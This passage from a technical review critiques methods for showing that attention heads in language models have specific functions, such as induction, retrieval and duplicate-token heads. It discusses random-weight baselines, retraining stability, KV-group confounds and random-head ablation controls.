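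### Choosing the random model

Random models differ mainly in the size of their weights. Networks usually start with small weights, which give attention scores close to zero. Two tokens with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 get attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so attention is nearly even. If the random weights are as large as trained ones, the scores might be 3 and −3, and the attention weights 0.998 and 0.002. Sharp attention can therefore appear without learning, because the model's weights are large. In a related result, Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, models with trained-size random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. Both kinds of random model are worth using as controls for a claim about how sharply a head attends.

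Méloux and colleagues list narrower controls as well. An analyst can randomise one block of the network and leave the rest trained. Randomising only layer 10, for example, would show whether an attention pattern there depends on that layer's own weights or would arise anyway from the trained input it receives. Partly trained checkpoints show when a pattern appears. In the theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), heads start unspecialised and then pick up different signals one after another. On this account, a head's role that is fully present at the first checkpoint would be suspicious. Varying the amount of training data allows a similar comparison. *Attention Head Specialization* does this and records how often the best head in a language model links a word to its grammatical parent.

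If a pattern is missing from all the random models, training produced it, but it may still have no use. The trace that the optimiser left in Morrow's small model would pass this test, although removing it barely changed the loss.

### Training the model again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same heads. They trained models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without feed-forward networks, and with two optimisers. They also trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small design with each optimiser, for a total of 26 configurations. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 small configuration five times, changing only the random starting weights.

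Head numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison can't match head 3 with head 3. Bali and colleagues instead took the attention patterns of one head on a set of 100 prompts and computed their cosine similarity with those of every head in the same layer of another copy. They kept the best match and averaged it over all the other copies:

stability of head i = average over copies of (highest similarity with any head in that layer)

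In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability also dipped in the middle layers of the other 8-layer and 12-layer models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches came from about the same depth.

These figures need a baseline because the cosine similarity of two attention patterns can be high even when the patterns clearly differ. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens and another gives 70 per cent to one token and 10 per cent to each of the rest. Their similarity for that position is still 0.69. An untrained model attends almost evenly everywhere, so its heads would match those of another untrained model almost perfectly. High stability therefore doesn't prove that a head has learned a function. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early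 and late layers closely resemble the others in their own layer, and a head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match in another copy of the model. A fairer score would subtract the head's similarity to an average head in the other model.

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because of the design. The paper attributes the drop to more variable interactions between tokens, but the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention pattern is the same in every head. Two heads that each put all their attention on one token in each row, and never on the same token after the first row, would still have a similarity of 0.20 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

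These problems affect the comparison of optimisers less, because it uses the same measure for both. AdamW, which includes weight decay, made heads clearly more stable than Adam did in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks. The models' prediction error hardly changed. A head's reproducibility therefore depends partly on a training choice that has little effect on performance.

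Low stability doesn't make a head an artifact either. In deeper layers, removing the less stable heads tended to do more damage, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream was also more stable than the heads, but that comparison uses a different similarity measure, which ignores rotations of the whole space, so the gap can't be quantified exactly. The difference fits the earlier observation that training constrains the sum of the heads more tightly than the individual terms. Two copies of a model may perform the same computation but divide it differently among their heads. In that case, "the model retrieves names in its middle layers" might be true of every copy even if "head 3 retrieves names" is true of only one.

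Retraining a model cannot rule out architectural artifacts, because the architecture stays the same. Every retrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B would have the same KV groups and the same rotary-pair speeds, so both would look stable across runs.

### Real heads and random groups of dimensions

Within a single model, researchers can test whether heads are better units than arbitrary groups of the same size. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tried this on ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their method, CODEC, estimates how much each internal dimension contributed to the score of the class the model chose. It adds up gradients as the input changes in ten steps from a neutral baseline to the actual image.

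They took the 768 numbers that enter a layer's output projection and summed the contributions within each head, which gave 12 totals per image. Then they assigned the 768 dimensions to 12 groups at random and did the same. If a few specialised heads drive each decision, the real totals should be more concentrated than the random ones. They measured concentration with the Hoyer index, which for n totals is:

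Hoyer index = (√n − sum of sizes / square root of the sum of squares) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 when all 12 heads contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. With three equally active heads it is 0.70, and with six it is 0.41.

Real heads scored slightly higher than random groups, but the difference was well within the variation between images. Individual dimensions were much more concentrated, sometimes scoring above 0.5. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are minimally specialised and that the active dimensions are scattered across them.

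The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that few images depend on just one or two heads. Twelve heads with entirely different functions would score zero if all of them were needed for every image, because the index measures whether different heads matter for different images. A test of specialisation would measure whether each head's contribution varies with image content in its own way.

Another problem with the baseline is that a random group's score depends on the particular weights as well as on the grouping. The sum of signed contributions over a whole head stays the same under any change of value coordinates, because the changes to the activity and to its gradient cancel. A random group's total can change, because the group takes some coordinates from one head and some from another. Repeating the comparison after several changes of coordinates would show how much this matters.

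### Heads as mixtures of smaller units

If heads are poor units, better ones may exist. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer, which they call Lorsa. It consists of thousands of small units that have their own attention patterns but write along only one direction each. The units learn to reproduce the original layer's output while only a few are active for any token:

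| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Units active per token | Separate sets of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Many units have narrow roles. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

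About a quarter of the units draw on several original heads. In Pythia-160M, for instance, one unit predicts "you" when a phrase containing that word repeats, and heads 0 and 7 of layer 5 contribute almost equally to it. An analyst who ablated only head 0 might find a modest effect and underestimate the mechanism.

The architecture favours the result for the remaining three quarters, because each original head has one attention pattern, and information that moves according to a particular pattern has to come from a head that has it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that real heads are good containers, which would contradict the CODEC result. A fair comparison would fit Lorsa to a model with random weights and count how many units draw on several heads.

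Lorsa also has an architectural constraint, because its units share query and key weights in groups (of 64 in Pythia-160M), as the query heads in a KV group share keys and values. He and colleagues observe that units in the same group often have related functions, and part of that resemblance comes from the sharing. They call the sharing a significant limitation, but they had to keep it because performance dropped when they gave units smaller query and key vectors.

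To judge whether the units are interpretable, He and colleagues used automatically written explanations. Lorsa scored about as well as sparse autoencoders, with six wins, three losses and 15 ties. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, scores of this general type barely differed between trained and random models, so they can't establish that training created the units. Better evidence is that Lorsa recovered units for several behaviours, such as continuing a number sequence, whose mechanisms other researchers had found with different methods.

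### Random heads from the same layers

When ablating a chosen set of heads changes a model's behaviour, the natural control is to ablate other heads. Many papers use one random set. In an audit of a method that selects and removes supposedly biased heads, Alam shows why one set is too few.

The models had to answer 80 questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined. The method selected ten heads in each model. For the control, Alam replaced every selected head with another from the same layer and repeated this ten times. The table gives the share of unfair answers:

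| Heads ablated | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.708 |
| The ten selected heads | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| Ten random heads, lowest and highest draw | 0.641 to 1.000 | 0.603 to 0.886 |

In both models, the result of removing the selected heads falls within the range for random sets, so there is no sign that removing them reduces bias. If Alam had drawn only one random set for Qwen, removing the selected heads could have looked better than removing random ones by 0.225 (if the draw scored 1.000) or worse by 0.134 (if it scored 0.641).

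The range leaves out one Qwen draw and two Llama draws in which more than 20 per cent of the answers were unclassifiable. Without this rule, broken text could be mistaken for fairness. For example, under another reading of the method's instructions, a different set of ten Llama heads lowered the unfair share from 0.708 to 0.582, but Alam excluded this apparent success because 25 of the 80 answers were unusable.

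Ten draws give only a rough test. If nine of them are usable and the selected set beats them all, the one-sided p-value is 1/10, because under the null hypothesis each of the ten sets is equally likely to rank first. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 usable draws.

*Head Pursuit* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also uses ten random sets of heads that match the selected set in size and layers, and it excludes the selected heads from them. This exclusion makes the contrast cleaner when the selection is small.

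### Could the experiment have found an effect?

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so Alam included a positive control. Alam applied the same procedure to fair answers instead of unfair ones, which selected heads that score highly when the model declines to choose. Removing these heads turned eight fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, while no unfair answers became fair (combined p = 0.000027).

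So the code, the questions and the scoring can reveal a change of this size. But the p-value doesn't show that these heads are specialised for refusing, at least in Qwen, because it compares the ablation with no ablation. In two of the random Qwen draws, 12 and 19 fair answers turned unfair, again with none changing in the other direction, although Alam scored those draws with a slightly earlier set of rules. In Llama, the unfair share after removing the refusal heads was above the random range, which is stronger evidence that they are special.

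Comparing with random heads also can't show what a selection score measures. In Qwen, the heads' bias scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a map built from the length of the answers, and four further checks indicated that the method was detecting length. Only changing the prompts showed that the length explanation was wrong. When Alam asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or in detail, length explained 1 per cent of the variation in the score among the brief answers. The choice of prompt explained 64 per cent of the variation overall. In the brief answers, fairness was almost inseparable from whether the answer named a social group.

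### A design that makes heads specialise

A design can also lead training towards specialised heads, whereas these comparisons treat the architecture as something to subtract. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, built small language models with 6 layers of 6 heads and varied how much the heads could mix. In the independent version, each head takes its values from its own slice of the stream that carries token information and writes its result back to that slice. Its queries and keys still use the whole stream. The dense version lets the heads mix freely, as in a standard transformer.

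This changes two of the earlier rules. Here, a block of the layer's output does belong to one head, and head 3 of one layer connects directly to head 3 of the next, so a head's number is meaningful.

Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly from a pronoun to its correct antecedent, for example from "she" to the person's name. Head 3 of layer 4 in the independent version did so in 48.3 per cent of the samples. In the dense version, accuracy was spread across heads at 25 to 30 per cent. The wiring does not assign pronouns to any head, so the model must have learned this role, but the independent design apparently made it easier for the role to concentrate in one head.

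The evidence is modest. The best of 36 heads will look good partly because it was picked for its score. Training each design several times would show whether a specialist appears regularly. The models have about 29 million parameters and learned from school texts. Attending to an antecedent also doesn't prove that the model uses it, which an ablation could test.

Separating the heads made them more specialised but raised the validation loss by 3.3 per cent. Separating the feed-forward networks as well raised it by 7.9 per cent. A model can therefore develop more specialised heads without predicting text any better.

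In another experiment, Kerce and Fox kept the model's width fixed and increased the number of heads from 4 to 16. The average difference between the heads' attention patterns rose from 0.42 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the heads' attention also became more focused, and sharply focused patterns overlap less even if their targets are random. This result is therefore weaker evidence of specialisation than the one on pronouns.

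### When a learned pattern follows the wiring

The hardest cases are patterns that are absent before training and then line up with the architecture. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, provide one in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how strongly each head could influence the queries of each head in a later layer. For an earlier head a and a later query head i that uses KV head j, the strength is:

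strength = norm of KⱼᵀQᵢOₐVₐ

The strengths from all 32 heads of an earlier layer form a profile of the later head. Profiles of heads in the same KV group had an average cosine similarity of 0.981, compared with 0.958 for heads in different groups. None of 10,000 random reassignments of heads to groups produced a gap as large. In an untrained copy, all the strengths would be about equal, so the gap would be close to zero.

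At least three explanations fit this pattern. First, the matrix Kⱼ appears in the formula for all four heads of a group, so once training makes it weight some directions more heavily, the four profiles shift together even if their queries have learned nothing in common. Second, the queries may have become alike because they trained against the same keys. Third, the model may work better when related heads share keys, and training may have produced such an arrangement. All three predict a pattern that is absent before training, appears in every retrained copy and is stronger than in random groups, so these comparisons can't separate them.

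Li and colleagues report a larger gap in the heads' activity, which they measured as the length of the vector each head writes at each token. Within a layer, the average correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in different groups. They consider this non-trivial because every query head has its own queries and output block. But the pattern may not be learned. Heads in a group already have similar outputs before training, and random output blocks barely alter which tokens get longer vectors. The correlation within groups could therefore start out high, and training may have reduced it. Running the same analysis on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights would settle this.

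Comparing matched models trained with and without GQA would show whether sharing keys causes the resemblance between query profiles, but not whether the resemblance helps the model. To test that, an analyst could convert a trained MHA model to GQA twice, grouping heads by similar profiles in one version and at random in the other, then train both further on the same data. If the version with similar heads grouped together reaches a lower loss on new text, related heads benefit from sharing keys and values. If the two perform equally well, the resemblance in Llama is more likely a by-product of the architecture.

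## How well-known head types fare under these checks

The best-known kinds of attention head were found in models with different architectures, so the same checks don't apply to all of them. A test for KV groups is meaningless in GPT-2, which uses MHA, but the evidence for a claim about a Llama model is incomplete without one. A claim that lacks a relevant test should not be counted as having failed it.

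### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Kowalski" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends from the second "Ada" to "Kowalski" and makes that name more likely to come next. The 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, made these heads well known.

The usual test feeds the model a block of L random tokens twice. In the second copy, the token at position t last appeared at t − L, so an induction head should attend to the token after that one:

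induction score of head i = average over t in the second copy of Aᵢ(t, t − L + 1)

The score uses only attention weights, not the output projection, so splitting that matrix in the wrong place can't distort it. If the heads are renumbered, each score moves with its head. Rewriting the queries and keys to produce an equivalent model doesn't change the attention weights, and the order of the tensors in the file has no effect once the software has loaded them correctly. Testing on random tokens rules out familiar phrases as an explanation for the score.

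An untrained model provides an easy baseline. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that attends evenly to everything scores about 0.014, so a score of 0.5 requires an explanation. RoPE is a reason to vary the block length L as well. If L is always 50, the right token is always 49 places back, and a head with a fixed preference for that distance would score well without matching anything. The slash heads found in recent models prefer much shorter distances, but varying L removes the problem altogether.

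The induction score doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, and it recognises only exact repetition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines both limits in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. The tool it describes displays a head's attention over a broad sample of text and computes an induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings. Early-layer induction heads often copy literally, but some middle-layer heads match more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. A low induction score is therefore weak evidence that a head does no induction.

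A head can also serve more than one function. An earlier Anthropic study identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text. On broad data, Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into 1 and 776. The three behaviours form separate clusters when the head's queries, keys or outputs are plotted along their main directions of variation. The output clusters are the strongest evidence of the three, because function-preserving rewrites can change the query and key plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses.

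The same reasoning applies to another of their heads, which seems to avoid linking a country with its own cities. The cosine similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys averaged −0.47, against 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A rewrite can change the size of these numbers but not the sign of any single comparison, because the dot product stays the same. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences listing five cities "in" a country, the country's name attended most to the one foreign city, a behavioural result that doesn't depend on coordinates.

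Induction heads thus pass the checks on labels and coordinates, but the effect of shared keys remains unchecked. To support induction, a token's key must carry information about the token before it, and in Llama-3.1-8B a single KV head with such keys could serve up to four induction heads. A count of induction heads in a GQA model may exceed the number of separate mechanisms. Results from GPT-2 cannot settle this because it has no KV groups, and it is unclear whether results from Haiku 3.5 could, because Anthropic has not published its attention design.

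### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads fetch information from far back in a text. Wu and colleagues introduced the category in 2024 and reported that ablating these heads makes a model invent facts. Much of the later work uses the category to save memory, by keeping distant keys and values only for the heads that need them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, mapped retrieval heads in two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for programming and one for reasoning. They placed a short passage at the beginning of a long document and repeated it at the end. A head's retrieval score is the total attention that a token in the second copy gives to the first copy, averaged over all tokens in the second copy. Few of the 1,536 query heads scored highly in either version, and almost all of those that did were in the second half of the layers.

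The score has the same advantages as the induction score and a similar ambiguity. For a needle of 20 tokens, a perfect induction head would score 0.95, because 19 of its 20 targets lie inside the earlier needle. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would score 1. The map therefore shows heads that find repeated text, a broader category than heads that find an answer.

Zhou and colleagues say the scores are so stable across documents that one long text is enough to classify every head. They report no correlation or overlap to support this, so readers cannot tell how many heads near the cutoff would change category with another document. They count the top 210 heads as retrieval heads, or 13.7 per cent of the total, which they round to 15.

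Other retrieval scores make different choices:

- *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) measures attention from a realistic question to the relevant documents, which doesn't require the answer to repeat the text word for word.
- *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) adds up attention from the prompt's last token to the passages marked as useful. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, its highest scorers are in the middle layers.
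- *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) repeats the measurement with an uninformative question and subtracts the result.

The empty-question score is subtracted because a head can attend to the evidence for reasons other than retrieval. If the marked passages make up a fifth of a prompt, a head that attends evenly scores 0.2 without retrieving anything. A head that scores 0.40 with the real question and 0.35 with the empty one gets 0.05 after the subtraction. The needle test needs a similar control. Many heads attend to the first token of any text, so they would score highly if the earlier needle included it. The low scores of most heads suggest that this problem wasn't widespread, but replacing the later needle with unrelated text would test for it directly.

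Because all these scores are based only on attention weights, they also cannot distinguish two heads that attend alike but have different output matrices. Gema and colleagues state this limitation as a formal result.

### Did anyone compare retrieval scores within KV groups?

Zhou and colleagues discuss the sharing of keys and values in terms of memory use, and don't test whether retrieval heads cluster in groups. They name only three heads, in layers 2, 24 and 43, so no two of them could share a KV head.

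The missing information affects how much of the KV cache must be stored in full. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 32 query heads and four KV heads each, so every KV head serves eight query heads. A KV head has to keep its distant keys and values if any of its query heads needs them. The 210 retrieval heads would therefore require full storage for only 27 of the 192 KV heads (14 per cent) if they came in complete groups, but for about 89 (46 per cent) if they were scattered at random over the second half of the layers.

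The paper's memory figures don't show which case is closer, because a window of recent tokens accounts for nearly everything a KV head keeps. In one layer, at a length of 64K tokens, query heads kept 10.8 per cent of tokens on average in the simplest retrieval task, and KV heads kept 12.3 per cent. Every non-retrieval head keeps the latest 8,192 tokens, which is already 12.5 per cent of the text.

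*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) classifies whole KV groups and gives every query head its group's label. This is a sensible way to save memory, but those labels can't be used as evidence that heads cluster by group, because they would show perfect clustering by construction. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* counted retrieval heads per group, but its averages don't show whether the heads cluster more than chance would predict.

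### What HydraHead shows about heads in one layer

Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence of function because they intervene on the heads. In Qwen3-1.7B, they replaced the number hidden in a long text with another of the same length, recorded each head's output on the altered text, and patched it into the original run. They held the later attention outputs fixed so other heads couldn't compensate. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones.

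Of the 448 query heads, 29 moved the answer by at least 1 per cent of the full difference between the two texts, and 407 moved it by less than half a per cent. Knocking out the top 1 per cent of heads made retrieval collapse, while knocking out the same number of random heads did little harm. Even in important layers, a few heads accounted for most of the effect.

As further evidence that heads in a layer do different things, they note that some pairs have nearly perpendicular outputs and that the heads favour different next tokens. An untrained model would probably show both patterns, since its heads have unrelated output matrices. This evidence lacks a baseline, but the patching evidence doesn't depend on it.

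A further test comes from the HydraHead design, which by default keeps full attention in a quarter of the heads. Tan and colleagues compared five ways of choosing that quarter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to find one hidden item:

| Heads that keep full attention | Texts of 16K and 32K tokens | Texts of 64K to 256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The last quarter of each layer, by number | 85.6 | 62.6 |
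| A random quarter of each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 |
| The highest-scoring quarter of each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| A random quarter of the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| The highest-scoring quarter of the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 |

The first two rows are close, as expected if head numbers are arbitrary. Comparing the second and third rows shows whether it matters which heads in a layer keep full attention. Choosing by importance helped by four points on the shorter texts and not at all on the longer ones. The large gain in the last row came from letting some layers have more full-attention heads than others. Tan and colleagues did not include a control that would separate the two effects by keeping the number of heads per layer from the last row and choosing the heads within each layer at random.

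The paper doesn't list the 29 heads or compare KV groups, but its memory figure allows an indirect check. Qwen3-1.7B has two query heads per KV head, so the 112 selected heads need between 56 and 112 of the 224 KV heads, or 25 to 50 per cent of the original storage. The reported figure is 35 per cent. If it counts every KV head with at least one selected query head, about 78 KV heads are in use, and about 34 of them serve two selected heads. Random placement over the whole model would give only 14 such pairs.

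Depth alone could explain this apparent clustering, because the selected heads are mostly in deep layers. If all 112 were in the last ten layers, placing them at random within those layers would produce about 39 pairs and a figure of 33 per cent. There is no sign of a further tendency for retrieval heads to share keys and values.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the 29 critical heads and the number the redesigned model needs. Performance already fell noticeably with full attention in a tenth of the heads. They suggest that the importance scores may be incomplete or that the training couldn't compensate for the change. Backup heads may also have hidden the importance of some heads.

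### Membership-testing heads

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, studied heads that respond when a token has already appeared in the text. The comparison is with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has stored, but it sometimes gives a false alarm for a new one, and false alarms become more common as it fills up. With n stored items, m bits and k hash functions (rules that assign each item to bits), their rate is approximately:

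false-alarm rate = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Balogh studied Pythia-160M and three sizes of GPT-2. All four models use multi-head attention, so there are no key-value groups to check. In GPT-2 small, Balogh compared attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence with attention from a new word to a random earlier position. Four heads had ratios between 51 and 146, while the next highest ratio was 2.7. Balogh found similar heads in the other three models but none in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small.

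One supporting test adds nothing because the top four heads on any measure would pass it. It compares these four heads, the highest-scoring of 144, with four chosen at random, which almost never have as high an average ratio.

In an early version of the experiment, the false-alarm curve of head 0 in layer 3 followed the Bloom filter formula almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect fit), but texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. Balogh then fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct tokens at the start, filling the rest with padding. The head now gave false alarms every time, even with only five distinct tokens, and so did ordinary heads used as controls. Its curve had come from the length of the text, and Balogh withdrew the Bloom filter label.

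The original claim clearly failed a check, and its author reported the failure. The new label, a head that attends to all earlier text regardless of content, is less certain. Such a head should have a ratio of about 1 in the first test, but this one had a ratio of 51. In ordinary text its ratio was 15, compared with 0.6 for control heads. The head may respond to repeated words after all and otherwise attend to the first token, which would count as a false alarm every time. But it ranks only 50th of 144 on a standard test for duplicate tokens. Repeating the experiment without counting the first token would help test this explanation.

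The three remaining heads passed the fixed-length control, but the evidence that one of them, head 11 of layer 1, works like a Bloom filter is weak. Its false-alarm rate was 62.7 per cent with five distinct tokens, 97.3 per cent with 20 and 100 per cent at higher counts. The Bloom filter formula fits with an R² of 1.0, but it has two adjustable parameters, and only the first two of the five points are informative. Balogh accepts that five points give the comparison little power.

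The control also lets the opening passage get longer as the number of distinct tokens increases. Elsewhere, the paper counts a false alarm whenever total attention to that passage exceeds 0.1. If this test uses the same threshold, a head that spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens would give the passage 0.025 with five tokens and 0.25 with 50, so it would appear to fill up. A better control would keep the passage the same length and vary the number of distinct tokens by repeating some of them.

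The other two heads, 1 and 5 in layer 0, rarely gave false alarms at any length. They and head 11 are among the top four duplicate-token heads, a category known from the 2022 study of the sentence about John and Mary. Balogh adds that they respond to repeated words of all kinds, more so than other heads in that category.

Ablation doesn't show that detecting repetition is their only job. The table gives the increase in perplexity after removing all four original candidates:

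| Replacement for the heads' output | Text with repeated words | Text without |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Average output | +9.3% | +13.0% |

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros makes the heads seem to matter only for repetition. Replacing them with averages, which Balogh prefers, harms the model's predictions on other text slightly more. The heads clearly detect repeated tokens, but the model also uses their output for other things.

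### "Cognitive" heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, assigned heads to eight broad functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, logical reasoning and mathematical calculation. They examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five other models. Using GPT-4o and human annotators, they divided 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labeled with one function.

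While the model answered these questions, they recorded what each head wrote to the residual stream at the answer's five most important tokens. They then trained a classifier to predict the function from all the heads together, and it was right 83.7 per cent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. A head's importance for a function is its activity multiplied by the gradient of the classifier's score for that function.

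The measured vectors stay the same when the model is rewritten without changing its function, apart from a possible bias term. The scores, however, measure the classifier directly and the model only indirectly. Each head's input to the classifier also includes the average output of its layer, so a head can score well because of information from other heads in that layer. If two heads carry the same information, the classifier can rely on either one, and retraining it might change which one it uses. Numbers are common in answers to calculation questions, so a classifier might be able to make some of these distinctions even with a random network. Ma and colleagues don't report a random-network baseline.

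They describe the functional heads as sparse. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, their cutoff selects 59 for calculation, 118 for retrieval and 142 for logical reasoning. Across all eight functions, it assigns 828 labels. Each function's set of heads is fairly sparse, but together the sets cover most of the model's heads unless the labels overlap heavily.

To test the labels, Ma and colleagues almost silenced the selected heads and compared the result with silencing an equal number of random heads. Their accuracy measure is the share of answers that remained similar to the original model's answers, so any disruption of the text counts as a loss of function. These are the percentages for two functions in Llama-3.1-8B:

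| Heads silenced | Retrieval questions | Knowledge-recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Knowledge-recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones, and the retrieval heads pass this comparison convincingly. The evidence that each type of head has a distinct function is weaker. Silencing the retrieval heads changed slightly more answers about knowledge than silencing the knowledge heads did, although a second measure of text similarity gave the opposite order. The calculation heads in Llama-3.2-3B failed the comparison with random heads, because silencing them left 80.1 per cent of calculation answers similar, compared with 69.7 per cent when random heads were silenced.

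The comparison also lacks a range over several random draws like the one in the audit of bias heads. In the paper's checklist, Ma and colleagues say their experiment doesn't require tests of statistical significance. Retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers, so the random heads should come from those layers too.

GQA raises the more basic question of what the experiment silenced. The text describes scaling down a head's output, but the formula scales its value matrix, which four query heads share in Llama-3.1-8B. If the code followed the formula, silencing 118 random heads would have affected about 99 KV heads and nearly 400 query heads. This sharing could not explain why silencing random heads did so little damage, because any other set of 118 could affect at most 472 query heads, only modestly more. But the results would then apply to KV groups, and the map of single heads would be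 untested.

Nobody has yet checked whether the retrieval heads on the map cluster by KV group. Ma and colleagues publish the map as heat maps without a list of heads, so readers cannot count the pairs that share a KV head. With a list, the calculation would be short. If the 118 retrieval heads were spread evenly over 32 layers, 162 pairs would be in the same layer, and about 16 of those (162 × 3/31) would share a KV head by chance. Both numbers would be higher if the heads were concentrated in the middle layers.

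Even a count well above chance would need careful interpretation, because heads in one group tend to have similar outputs and the classifier may credit several of them or an arbitrary one. Silencing the heads of a group one at a time would show which ones the model depends on. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each head as having one function, though a head may have several or change function with context.
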